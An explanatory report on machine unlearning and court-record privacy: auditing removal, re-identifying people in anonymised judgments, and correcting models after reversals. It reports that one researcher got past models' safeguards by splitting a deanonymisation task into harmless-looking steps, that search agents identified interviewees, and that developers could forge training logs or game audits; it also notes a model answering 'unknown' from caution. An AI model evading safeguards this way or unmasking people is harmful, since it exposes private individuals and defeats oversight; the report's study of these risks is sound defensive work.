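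All four methods failed in tests on image classifiers, with 128 rounds for each setting. The tester won more than 60% of the time no matter how few pictures the referee removed, and every time when the referee removed a whole category, such as all the dogs. The tester could often identify edited models because they behaved too much like the original. One method is supposed to come with a mathematical certificate, but the tester identified its models every time in the rounds that varied how much random noise the method added.

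Brimhall and colleagues also proved that no unlearning method without randomness can win this game when the model is a neural network trained in the ordinary way, because the tester can run the same edit on the original model and see which of the two candidates matches the result exactly.

The game is a very demanding standard, because the tester has the original model, all the training data and the unlearning method, none of which a landlord has. If the tester wins, that shows only that engineers edited the model, which a developer responding to an erasure request would admit, and not that anyone can recover the conviction.

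A risk score is easy to compare with a retrained version, but a company that has retrained its score might as well use the new version. Retraining a large language model for a test makes no more sense than retraining it to remove the record. Miao and colleagues try to avoid retraining for models that a company has fine-tuned on private data. They measure the probability that the edited model gives to the few words that matter in each answer (in case A, perhaps "shoplifting" and "2017"). They then compare it with the probability from the general model that the company started from, after adjusting for the effect of the other fine-tuning.

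The method assumes that people rarely ask to remove anything in the general model's training data, since most of it is public. That assumption fails for records that a court later seals. A general model that learned a sealed conviction from a public archive would be a poor standard of comparison.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tests the certificates for unlearning methods. A certified method guarantees that the edited model will be close to a retrained one, and the number ε measures how close. The researchers choose a pool of records, train a model on a random half of the pool along with the other data, and use the method to remove that half. They then use the edited model to guess which records were in that half. If they guess correctly too often, they can calculate a minimum value for ε.

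For two methods whose guarantees applied to the models tested, the calculated minimum ε was at or near zero when the guarantees were strict. Uncertified methods often produced values in the tens. The worst result, 142.5, came from a method based on the same kind of curvature step that works for simple risk scores. Its proof assumes a bowl-shaped error, which the neural network it was used on doesn't have. An ε that high means almost no protection. Even with an ε of 3, a membership test that wrongly flags 5% of retrained models could flag about 95% of the edited ones.

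A low result is much weaker evidence than a high one. The audit gave about zero for one method even though its certificate allowed an ε of 100,000, which is practically no guarantee. The result can also depend on the data, since gradient ascent on the forget set scored 79.5 on photographs but 0.17 on a small model trained on Shakespeare. A regulator could use such an audit to disprove a developer's claim, but not to confirm it.

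The audit also tests a removal method, not a particular finished model. Auditing the uncertified methods took 60 rounds of training and removal. Sixty training runs of a small fine-tuned legal model, at 53 minutes each, would take about 53 hours and cost roughly $145 in computing. Sixty runs of a general model that costs $190 million to train would cost more than $11 billion.

### Training the model a little further

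The last test checks whether removed knowledge is gone or only hard to reach. The tester trains the edited model briefly on other material, then asks about the removed subject again. If the knowledge returns, which is called relearning, the editing probably left it in the weights. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues describe, a model edited with RMU answered 29.9% of questions on hazardous biology correctly. After further training on five examples that were not about the removed material, it answered 62.4% correctly, close to its 64.4% before the edit.

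Five harmless examples could hardly teach a model that much biology. But relearning tests can also teach a model how to answer the test questions. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. It then did significantly better on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known anything about. It must have picked up patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

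Testers can control for this by giving the same further training to a model that was never trained on the record. Suppose they train both models on other people's shoplifting opinions and then ask about the defendant in case A. Both may well answer "shoplifting" because the further training was about shoplifting. If only the edited model also gives the right year and town, the editing left the conviction in its weights.

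If neither model gives them, that much training on those examples did not bring the knowledge back. This is better evidence of removal than an unanswered question, but more training, or training on different text, might still bring it back. The test requires the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, so the shoplifter probably can't run it on a commercial chatbot. It matters most for models with published weights, which anyone can train however they like.

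### Why the weights cannot prove deletion

These tests can show that a record is still there, but they cannot prove that it is gone. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that stronger tests alone would not solve this problem, because training with or without a given record can produce the same weights.

The simplest example is the crude risk score based on 1,000 people with a theft conviction. Its single weight is −0.4055 because 400 of them were rearrested. Replacing one of the 400 with someone else who was rearrested leaves the weight unchanged, so nobody can tell from the weight which of the two people was in the file.

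Something similar is possible with neural networks because each training step averages the weight changes computed from a batch of examples, and two different batches can have almost the same average. Thudi and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits. For steps that had used a particular image, they searched the remaining images for a substitute batch that would change the weights in nearly the same way. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed by about one part in a million. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, such substitutes become almost certain to exist as batches get larger.

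A developer might offer its training log as proof that it removed a record. The log lists the model's checkpoints and the batch used to get from each checkpoint to the next, so an auditor can repeat the steps and check whether they produce the same checkpoints. A dishonest developer could keep its old model, replace every logged batch that contained the shoplifting opinion, and present the altered log as evidence of retraining.

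Thudi and colleagues conclude that whether a model has unlearned something depends on the process that produced it, not on its weights. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise calls definitions that compare a model with a retrained one "generally not auditable", and proposes a statistical condition on the model's output that outsiders could check instead.

The argument limits what anyone can prove, but it does not help a developer whose model recites the opinion. Text without the shoplifter's name is very unlikely to teach a model to connect that name with that offence, even though some other set of documents might in principle have produced the same weights.

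### Auditing the training process

Forging a log is also harder in practice than in theory. Even when a log is genuine, an auditor who repeats a training step can get a slightly different result, because different chips round numbers differently. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these differences for several kinds of network, including the type that language models use. Existing forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who repeats a forged step should notice. A better forgery might escape detection, but they suspect that finding a perfect one may be computationally infeasible.

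Risk scores are an exception. If a score uses ten simple facts, many defendants will have identical rows, and swapping one of those rows for another leaves no error. This does the person little harm, because a row that others share doesn't identify anyone.

An auditor can't repeat every step of a large training run, and a random sample may miss a single person's record. If a run has a million steps and the developer forged the 12 that used copies of the shoplifting opinion, an auditor who repeats 10,000 random steps has only an 11% chance of finding a forged one. But if the developer had forged 170,000 steps to avoid removing Connecticut's erased records, repeating just 25 random steps would have a 99% chance of finding one. Like membership inference, this audit protects large groups much better than it protects one person.

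Signed records make the auditor's job easier. A developer can calculate a fingerprint of each training file, each checkpoint and the finished model. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer can deposit these fingerprints with a third party and digitally sign each log entry. A signature can't prove that an entry was true when the developer wrote it, but it does stop the developer from changing the entry unnoticed.

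Deposited fingerprints would expose the forgery that Thudi and colleagues describe, because the forger keeps the old checkpoints and changes only the list of documents. Genuine retraining would change the checkpoints from the point where the opinion first appeared. The auditor should also check that the fingerprint of the model customers use matches the last one in the log. A developer could still try the forgeries described in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024), such as inventing the checkpoints first and working out matching data afterwards, or starting from a model that isn't really untrained.

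Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied audits that use cryptography to check a model without revealing its weights. They found that a company that sees the test data in advance can choose its training data so that the model passes. One of their models scored over 99% on the audit and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable.

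Luck and colleagues propose that the company commit to its model before it sees the test. A cryptographic commitment keeps the model hidden and prevents the company from changing it later. They studied accuracy, fairness and privacy, not unlearning, but the problem is worse for court records because a developer has to know which record to remove, so it always knows the subject of the test in advance. The tester can only make sure the developer hasn't seen the questions.

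### Testing for a sealed record

Nearly all of these tests require information from the record. Extraction starts from the opinion's opening words, and membership inference needs its full text. Even a direct question requires the person's name, and a tester must know the offence to check the answer. But sealing is meant to keep this information from people like testers. New York lets researchers use sealed records only after someone removes all identifying information, so a tester would not get the name they need to ask about.

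The developer already has the record, at least until it finishes the removal, so the main risk comes from everyone else involved in the test. Miao and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini to pick out the important words in each answer. That is harmless when the answers are about invented authors, but testing for a sealed conviction this way would send the record to another AI company. A public benchmark of sealed court records would also be hard to build, because publishing the questions would reveal the convictions.

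Deleting a record also makes it harder to check whether later models contain it. A Texas company that destroys its file when it receives an expunction order can't test its next model for that conviction, but keeping the file for testing would break the rule that requires the company to destroy it.

The shoplifter already knows the facts, so they can test for them without breaching secrecy. However, the developer's logs will contain the questions, and if the developer trains on its users' conversations, the test could put the conviction into a later model. A developer could solve this with a test page that keeps no logs. The person would still have only black-box access, and many people would not know what to ask.

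A court-appointed examiner looks more promising. Courts usually keep their own sealed files, and American federal judges can already appoint neutral experts. No court appears to have appointed one for this purpose, but the procedure could be fairly simple. The developer would deposit a fingerprint of its model. The court would then give the examiner the sealed file under a confidentiality order, and the examiner would write new questions and test the model with them. The developer could destroy its own copy of the file, because the court could supply it again when the next model comes out. This would not work if the court had also destroyed its file.

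The examiner would have to protect the secrets of both the developer and the person whose record was meant to be removed. A developer won't want to hand over weights that cost $190 million to train, and an examiner who sends questions through the developer's own systems reveals those questions to the developer. The examiner could instead test the model on an isolated computer on the developer's premises that only the examiner can use. The examiner's report should give totals, because a public finding that a named person's conviction had been removed from the model would disclose the conviction.

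Appointing an expert for each expunged misdemeanour would cost far too much. A court system that seals records in bulk could give one examiner a random sample of a few hundred records that appeared in published opinions, which is also where membership inference works best. Anyone with a particular reason to worry, such as a person whose conviction a chatbot has disclosed, could ask the court for an individual test.

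Invented cases would avoid the secrecy problem. An auditor could write opinions about defendants who don't exist, have the developer add them to its private training files in several versions, and later order their removal. Anyone could then test for them, and researchers could publish the results. But a developer who recognises the invented cases can remove them more carefully than real ones. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that dishonest providers can game a similar check that relies on planted backdoors. So the auditor would have to make the cases look ordinary and name them only when ordering their removal, in a batch with real ones.

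## Identifying people in sealed or anonymised cases

Even after a court removes a person's name from an opinion and a developer removes it from a model, somebody may still be able to work out whose case it was. Researchers call this re-identification, and it can happen in three main ways. A language model may have memorised the name from a copy of the original opinion in its training data. An AI system may link the details left in an anonymised judgment to news stories and other public pages. Or someone may compare a model's versions from before and after a removal and see what the developer removed.

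Removing a name from a model's weights addresses memorisation, but someone can still identify the person by linking the case to a news story that remains online. Removal can also expose the person, because it creates a difference that someone can find by comparing versions from before and after.

### Early tests on Swiss judgments

Swiss courts publish many rulings without the parties' names, and Swiss newspapers have large searchable archives, so researchers tried linking the two early on. In 2019 Vokinger and Mühlematter matched medical terms in Swiss judgments with public information about medicines, and identified the companies and medicines involved in 84% of the judgments they studied. They did not identify private individuals. Their method would be harder to use on shoplifters, for example, because no public register lists them by the facts of their cases, whereas a drug usually has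 one manufacturer that anyone can look up.

In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) gave language models 7,673 anonymised rulings by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from 2019 and asked for the missing names. The court, which knew the names, checked the plausible guesses. The models identified one person. The researchers tested GPT-4 only on the 50 rulings for which other models had made the most believable guesses, and it kept replying that the person was not in the text. It may not have known the names, or its developer may have trained it not to give them.

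The researchers then took seven rulings whose defendants they had already identified by hand, which was slow because each newspaper article gave only some of the details and each case needed several. Without the articles, no model named anyone. When a retrieval system supplied the relevant articles, GPT-4 identified five of the seven people and GPT-3.5 identified four, though usually with only part of the name. Both missed the two cases that humans had found easiest.

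Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk of identification was minimal in the vast majority of cases. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (August 2025) still cited that finding, but the finding is out of date. The models from 2023 failed mainly because nobody had given them the right articles, which took people a great deal of work to find. Agents, language models that can run web searches and decide what to look for next, now do that work themselves.

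### Agents that search the web

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after redacting some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews in which a scientist discussed published work and had an agent look for the publication. The agent found the right publication for six. Some were dissertations, which identified the scientist because they have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Li got past the models' safeguards by splitting the job into steps that looked harmless. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

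Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the scientists and believe they identified nine, with two wrong answers. They also took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed everything that identified them directly, and gave an agent a summary of what was left. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per person. Lermen and colleagues point out that these users were easier to find than most anonymous users because they had never tried to hide.

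In both studies of the interviews, the researchers had to judge for themselves whether a match was right. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) avoided this by writing 822 invented interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best of 15 set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Three models did so in 15% to 28% without web search, so memorisation and linking can both contribute to the same answer.

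When the person's name appeared in the search results, the agents picked it correctly 91% of the time, so the main difficulty is finding the right page. For the six strongest set-ups, keeping only the answers that the agents themselves rated as high-confidence raised the share that were correct from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker can therefore run an agent on thousands of documents and discard the low-confidence guesses.

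Wen and Li tested defences on 143 of the interviews. At least one set-up had solved each of them. The figures are averages over 12 set-ups.

| Defence | Interviews identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Software masks names, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| The same, and a model rewords the text | 45.9% |
| Software masks the passages that a model trained on earlier attacks picks out | 35.1% |
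| Plausible false details replace the identifying ones | 34.2% |
| An instruction tells the agent not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

When names were masked, which is close to what most courts do, at least one set-up could still identify the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Rewording a judgment or adding false details would defeat the purpose of publishing it, and some agents dismissed the false details as transcription errors anyway. The instruction worked best, but only the operator of a service can impose it, and anyone who downloads a model can leave it out. The instruction's score also overstates the protection, because among the replies that withheld the name, 37% came from agents that had already found it in their searches, and 58% still described the person in some detail.

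### What carries over to court rulings

Nobody appears to have tested one of these search agents on anonymised court rulings. The interviews are an imperfect substitute, because people in them talk about careers that their own websites also describe. Wen and Li's 48% also comes from people who had deliberately put themselves on the internet. In the real Anthropic interviews, Wen and Li could confirm 43 matches out of 1,250, or 3.4%, which is probably a better guide for ordinary people.

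Tests with human attackers suggest that the risk of identifying someone in an anonymised judgment depends mostly on whether the press covered the case. *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) describes a test in which six people had 35 minutes for each of ten German district-court judgments, chosen because they contained many risky details. They identified no private individuals, but they did work out an insurance company from the format of its reference number and a city from its rent index. In a second test, on 17 published judgments from more prominent regional-court cases, a few attacks succeeded, mostly because newspapers had reported the case.

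An ordinary shoplifting conviction that no newspaper covered is therefore probably safe from linking, provided the opinion was never published with the defendant's name. The bookkeeper in case B is much easier to identify because newspapers reported the conviction. An agent with the anonymised ruling would need only the town, the year and the amount of money to find the name.

Case A falls in between because of when courts redact judgments, and press coverage has little to do with it. Courts in Switzerland and Germany usually anonymise a judgment before releasing it, while an American court that expunges a case redacts an opinion that has been public for years. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) tested how much access to the original text helps re-identification. They masked the personal details in 127 judgments of the European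 Court of Human Rights and had a small language model fill in the blanks with the help of a document collection. When the collection held summaries, legal reports and similar background, the model recovered 5% to 8% of the direct identifiers, such as names. When it also held the original judgments, the model recovered 81.5%.

Charpentier and Lison call this a worst case, but it is the normal case for an expunged American conviction, because the unredacted opinion survives in bulk files that other people downloaded. An attacker who has such a file does not need AI, because searching it for one distinctive sentence from the redacted opinion will bring up the original. Later opinions that cite the shoplifting case by name are another weakness. An American citation gives the volume and page where the opinion was printed, so an agent could search for that volume and page and find the shoplifter's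 name in somebody else's case.

Naming the wrong person may do as much harm as naming the right one. When Wen and Li's agents had the right person in their search results and still failed, they named somebody else 82% of the time. A landlord who asks an agent to name the defendant in the self-service till case might get the name of an innocent person in the same town, and neither the landlord nor that person would know about the mistake.

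### Comparing a model before and after a removal

Removing a record from a trained model can reveal which record was removed. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early attack that compared a model's predictions for a record before and after unlearning. If the model fitted the record noticeably better before, the record was probably among those removed. The attack did well even on models that fit new data about as well as their training data, a case that is difficult for ordinary membership inference. A later attack worked out features of the removed records from the two versions of the model.

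For example, one man in a file of 50,000 defendants scored 2 on earlier convictions and was rearrested. When the company refits its risk score without him, the weight on earlier convictions falls by 0.000133 and the baseline by 0.000067. Anyone who has the exact weights of both versions can divide the first change by the second to get 2, his score on earlier convictions. The fall in the baseline also shows that he was rearrested, because removing someone who wasn't rearrested would have raised it.

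The same trick works for a score with many inputs, because it is the influence formula for subtracting a defendant run backwards:

∇ℓ(z, θ) ≈ n H (θ₋z − θ)

For logistic regression, the gradient on the left equals (p − y) × (1, x₁, x₂, …), where p is the man's predicted risk, y is 1 if he was rearrested and 0 if he was not, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the facts in his row. Dividing every entry by the first one leaves the row. The attacker needs to know n, the number of defendants, and H, the curvature table, which they could estimate from similar data. They would then have the man's age, charge and earlier convictions, but not his name. Someone who knows that a particular court expunged one case that month might be able to identify him from those facts.

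Perfect retraining does not prevent the attack, because the attack relies on the difference between two accurate models. The noise in certified unlearning probably won't help much either, since engineers make it just large enough to hide the error left after the removal, and the record's whole effect is usually bigger. Removing many people at once works better. If the company removes 200 defendants in one refit, the formula gives only their combined effect, and the attacker can't separate them. Batching also saves developers money. Rounding the percentage shown to judges to a whole number and keeping the exact weights private also protect the people whose records are removed.

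Editing a language model's weights may reveal more about what was changed than retraining would, because the edited model starts from the old weights and almost all its differences from the original come from the edit. Nobody appears to have tested this on court records.

Zheng and colleagues object that attackers rarely have both the old and new models, because a company normally replaces the old one as soon as the new one is ready. They therefore asked what an attacker could learn from the new model alone. They used five unlearning methods to remove a whole category from classifiers that sort small images, then tried to work out which category was missing. For each category, one of their attacks searches for an input that makes the model as confident as possible in that category. The confidence stays low for the removed category. This attack needs no training data, and one version needs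 only the model's output probabilities. Zheng and colleagues report that their attacks could effectively identify the missing category.

Removing a whole category of records is very different from removing one person's record. The nearest equivalent in a court model would be a judgment predictor from which a developer removed every conviction for an offence that the state had abolished and expunged. The attack would reveal that the developer had removed that offence, which anybody could guess from the statute. The attack has not been tested on single records or on language models. It is also wrong to assume that the old version is gone if the model's weights were published, and even with a commercial chatbot, somebody may have saved its earlier answers.

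### Removing names before publication

If a court removes the names before it publishes a judgment, developers never train on them and nobody has to remove them later. But anonymising judgments takes a lot of work, and German courts decide about 1.5 million cases a year. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, reports in *Open Data in der Justiz* (2026) that only about 3.5% of the decisions that civil and administrative courts made in 2023 and 2024 are in public databases. Doan Dang and Werner (2025), in *Wie robust ist die vollautomatische Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen?*, attribute the shortage to the cost of anonymising by hand.

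Researchers judge anonymising software mainly by recall, the share of passages needing removal that it finds. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses a program that suggests passages to its staff, who make the final decision. Whether a word needs removing depends heavily on context. "Zurich" must be removed when it is part of an insurance company's name but can stay when it means the city. Niklaus, Mamié and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings*, trained models for the program on about 119,000 rulings. The best model found 92.57% of the passages needing removal. When the program replaced every detected term throughout the document, the best recall rose to 94.95%, but it also removed more text that could have stayed.

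The German project AnGer aims to anonymise court judgments without a human check. Its reference annotations are better than most, because five or six people worked on every judgment in its test collection. According to FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's final report on the project, *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis „Automatische Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen für E-Justice und Legal-Tech (AnGer)“*, a model trained on district-court judgments about rent and traffic found 99.34% of the high-risk passages in judgments of that kind. On higher-court judgments, its recall dropped to 95.76%. Further training on higher-court cases raised it above 99% in ten of eleven legal fields. The exception was intellectual property, where judgments contain many song titles and authors' names.

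These fields are nearly all civil. *Deep text anonymisation for German legal documents* (Evert, 2024) gives one result for complaints in criminal and regulatory-fine cases. An earlier model found 95.68% of the direct identifiers in them, and extra training on higher-court judgments made no difference. There is therefore least evidence that the software works on the records courts most often seal.

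Stephanie Evert, who led the project, argues that having a person check the result at the end adds little. In an interview with heise online, *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*, she says that people trust better software more and check its output less carefully. Her example is a witness whose surname is also an ordinary German word, which the software missed every time. She is probably right about people rereading a long finished text. But a court has the names of the parties, and usually of the witnesses, on file, and a simple search for those names would have caught this surname.

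### Why 99% recall still exposes people

The 99% applies to each passage, and a judgment has many. The higher-court collection that Doan Dang and Werner describe has 21,787 names, addresses and number plates in 1,229 judgments, or about 18 in each. If the software finds each one with a probability of 0.99, and its misses are independent of each other, the chance that it finds all 18 is:

0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.835

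About 16.5% of judgments would therefore still contain at least one. If Germany published all 1.5 million of its judgments each year, that would be about 250,000 a year.

| Recall per identifier | Judgments with at least one miss | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 900,000 |
| 99% | 17% | 250,000 |
| 99.34% | 11% | 170,000 |
| 99.9% | 1.8% | 27,000 |

Evert warns that an error rate of 5% would mean 75,000 leaks a year, but this figure assumes only one chance of error per judgment. If the software misses 5% of identifiers, about twelve times as many judgments would be affected. To keep the share of affected judgments to 1%, it would need to find about 99.94% of identifiers.

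The table overstates the danger, partly because misses tend to come in clusters. In Evert's district-court test, the software missed 35 of 2,831 direct identifiers, and seven of the 35 referred to the same witness in one judgment. At 99% recall, the software would miss 270,000 identifiers a year, but if each affected judgment contained five of them on average, only 54,000 judgments would be affected.

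Many misses are also harmless. Doan Dang and Werner looked at 117 judgments in which the software had made exactly one error of this kind. In 51, it had mostly marked the passage's boundaries wrongly. In another 24 the answer key was wrong, and in 23 the missed detail was not a direct identifier. The remaining 19, or 16%, were real misses. Applying that share to the 250,000 leaves about 40,000 judgments a year, and allowing for clusters as well might reduce that to nearer 10,000.

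The university's report finds that its software does at least as well as the usual manual anonymisation, which is a good argument for using it on the judgments that courts publish now. It is a weaker argument for publishing everything, because German courts publish fewer than 3% of their judgments, and publishing them all at the same error rate would expose more than 30 times as many people. A missed name that appears in only one document is unlikely to stay in a language model's weights, but a search agent could still find it.

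American courts and CourtListener often replace names with initials, but there is fairly strong evidence that initials make people easier to identify than omitting the name completely. Evert's 2025 talk summarises an experiment in which 54 law students tried to identify people and organisations in 50 published German judgments. Initials appeared in confirmed identifications almost four times as often as complete omissions, although the judgments contained roughly equal numbers of each. The researchers recommended never using initials, but some German courts still dismiss complaints on the ground that initials are enough.

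Evert prefers realistic invented names. They make the text easier to read, and if anonymisation misses a real name, readers cannot tell it from the invented ones. But a model trained on a judgment in which an invented "Anna Keller" steals from a shop may link that offence to a real Anna Keller. A developer can avoid this by replacing the names with "the defendant" or "the first witness" before training, which keeps the reasoning without leaving a name for the model to learn.

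## Correcting a model after a judgment is reversed or overruled

A lawyer defending a fraud case in 2027 would want to read both rulings in case B. The trial judge accepted certain evidence as proof of intent to deceive, and the appeals court explained why it wasn't enough. Anyone convicted in 2024 on similar evidence could base an appeal on the difference between the two rulings. A model couldn't help with this if the trial ruling had been removed from it, and it might recommend that ruling as good authority if it lacked the appeals court's decision.

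Forgetting is the wrong aim when a judgment is reversed or overruled, and the right correction depends on the kind of model. A risk score or judgment predictor may have learned from an outcome label that is now wrong, and its developer can usually change the label and refit the model. A language model may cite a ruling that a higher court has since reversed or overruled. Its training text accurately reproduced the first court's ruling, so there is no wrong label to change, but the model lacks information about the later decision.

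### Which labels a reversal changes

A judgment predictor may model either trial verdicts or final outcomes. Its developer can therefore store both the 2022 verdict and the 2026 reversal in case B, with their dates, and use whichever one the model is meant to predict.

Risk scores need similar care, because developers define reoffending in different ways. A reversal makes the label wrong if it records a new conviction, but not if it records a rearrest, since the arrest did happen. The same conviction can also be an input to the model, counted among the earlier convictions of a person whom police arrested again years later.

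When a court reverses a conviction for insufficient evidence, the person cannot be tried again, so a label that records convictions is easy to correct. But courts overturn many convictions without deciding whether the person committed the offence. If the score is meant to predict behaviour, changing the label to "did not reoffend" would then be a guess, and the developer may do better to delete the row.

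### Mass reversals

One wrong label rarely matters much, but sometimes thousands of convictions are overturned together because they all relied on the same bad evidence. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over shortfalls that its faulty Horizon accounting software had reported. On 24 May 2024, an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in England and Wales that met certain conditions, such as the date and type of the offence and whether the branch used Horizon. Officials then had to work out whose convictions met them.

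By 16 May 2025, officials had identified 2,136 quashed convictions of 596 people, plus 21 convictions of nine people in Royal Mail cases, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025). The total excluding Royal Mail cases had been 2,141 in March and fell as officials reassessed cases. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026) summarises a later letter that puts the number of people at 611 and mentions 29 who qualified only after officials received more evidence. Scotland passed its own Act, which had quashed 64 convictions by February 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation*.

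A developer trying to correct these labels would have the same problems as the officials, with less information. The Ministry received 944 records from the Post Office and the Crown Prosecution Service, and 40 lacked enough detail to trace a conviction. Its sources, including police, court and Post Office records, were also inconsistent with each other.

Downloading fresh official data doesn't guarantee corrected labels either. In *Quashing convictions*, an article for the charity Unlock, Shepherd explains that quashed convictions aren't automatically removed from the Police National Computer, and that local police records may keep them even after they are removed there. The Ministry says it will amend the records of everyone whose Horizon convictions were quashed, including people it can't contact. Other groups may have to ask for their records to be corrected. Shepherd wrote the article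 after a magistrate ruled against six fast-track prosecutions for rail fare evasion, which put around 74,000 others in doubt.

Massachusetts could identify the affected cases more easily. After the chemist Annie Dookhan's misconduct at a state drug laboratory, seven district attorneys gave the state's highest court lists of 21,587 cases that they would not or could not prosecute again. The court approved the dismissals in 2017, as the Associated Press' *Court Formally Tosses Over 21,000 Tainted Drug Cases* reported. A year later, it dismissed about 11,000 more convictions because of misconduct by a second chemist, Sonja Farak, according to New England Public Media (2018).

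The harder question in Massachusetts is what the new label should be. Prosecutors dropped these cases because the tests were unreliable, but in many of the cases the substance may well have been a drug. Changing every label to "did not reoffend" would probably overcorrect, while leaving the labels alone would count convictions that the law no longer recognises.

A model of trial verdicts trained on the Horizon cases would learn that a shortfall in the branch accounts tends to lead to a conviction. A prosecutor who relied on it today would repeat the courts' mistake. The developer therefore has a good reason to leave those cases out, even though their labels accurately record what the courts decided.

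### How far a block of labels moves a score

Suppose a risk score rates people with an earlier drug conviction by the share of them who were convicted again within three years. In the data, 4,000 of 10,000 people were convicted again, so the score is 40%. A court then dismisses 1,000 of the 4,000 new convictions because of a dishonest chemist.

| What the company does with the 1,000 | New convictions | People in the group | Score |
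|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the labels alone | 4,000 | 10,000 | 40% |
| Deletes the rows | 3,000 | 9,000 | 33.3% |
| Changes the labels to "no new conviction" | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30% |

Changing the labels moves the score further than deleting the rows, because it also counts 1,000 more people as having stayed out of trouble. If the court's chart marks 35% and above as "high", either correction takes every future defendant in this group out of the high band, even those with no connection to the laboratory.

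Correcting the data can raise scores for people whose convictions stand. Suppose 1,000 people in the data have exactly one earlier conviction, and police rearrested 300 of them (30%). If 100 of the 1,000 were wrongly convicted branch managers, and police rearrested only five of those, moving them to the group with no convictions leaves 295 rearrests among 900 people, or 32.8%. Including the branch managers had made the others with one conviction look less likely to be rearrested than they were.

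About 2,000 Horizon convictions would hardly change a national score that has a single weight for "any earlier conviction", but they could change it considerably if it had a separate weight for false accounting by people in positions of trust.

### Label unlearning

A company that has deleted its data can't correct the table and refit its score, but it may be able to use label unlearning, which Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, introduced. They extended the influence formula from removing a record to replacing it with a corrected one:

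Δθ = −H⁻¹ [ Σ ∇ℓ(z̃, θ) − Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ) ]

Δθ is the change in the weights, z is a record with its old label, z̃ is the same record with the new label, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the model's error on it. H is the curvature of the total error over all the records. The first sum adjusts the model to fit the corrected records, and subtracting the second cancels the effect of the old ones.

In a logistic regression, changing a label from 1 to 0 changes that record's gradient, (p − y) times its inputs, by exactly the inputs. The drug score has a single weight with an input of 1, so each changed label adds 1 to the difference between the sums:

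Δθ = −1,000 ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 0.6) = −0.417

The old weight was ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405, so the new one is −0.822, which gives a risk of 30.5%. A full refit gives 30.0%, as does applying the formula a second time from the new weight. The first update's error of 0.5 percentage points is small for a correction to a tenth of the data.

Warnecke and colleagues proved a guarantee for corrections under the same conditions as for the certified removal of whole records, but the guarantee is weakest for mass reversals. When the corrections are to inputs, the limit on the leftover error grows with the square of the number of corrected records, so it is a million times as large for 1,000 records as for one.

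The method was also tested on neural networks, where it has no guarantee. One test involved pictures that an attacker had deliberately mislabeled. In another, on a language model with 3.3 million weights, the update took less than 30 seconds.

In a language model, the label is the next word. Engineers could in principle use the formula to replace "guilty" after "the jury found the bookkeeper", but this would be a mistake because the jury did return that verdict.

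### How well language models recognise dead law

Models have often made mistakes about dead law even with the later ruling in front of them.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five models using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later case explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave each model the full text of the later opinion (median length about 17,600 words) and asked which case it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. An answer counted as correct only if it named every overruled case, and models often found one and missed another.

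The researchers then named the earlier case and asked whether the later one had overruled it. The right answer was always yes. GPT-5 scored 75%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42% because Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times. Gemini had named the overruled case without help in 173 of the same opinions, so its low score probably has more to do with caution than with an inability to identify the overruling. Both models scored 100% when the researchers swapped the names and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, but the dates alone are enough to answer that.

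GPT-5 also did much worse on old opinions. It identified 82% of the overruled cases when the later decision dated from 1954 or after, and 35% when it dated from before 1882, though the older group has only 17 pairs. Newer models, which probably read long opinions better, have since replaced both. The test also measures reading, not recall from memory. In 2024, most models relying on memory did no better than random guessing about how one case relates to another, according to Legal Dive's account of a Stanford study.

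Models can also err in the opposite direction and apply the newest law when an older one governs. For example, a Chinese court hearing a dispute in 2023 over a guarantee signed in 2016 will normally apply the law in force in 2016, although the Civil Code replaced it in 2021.

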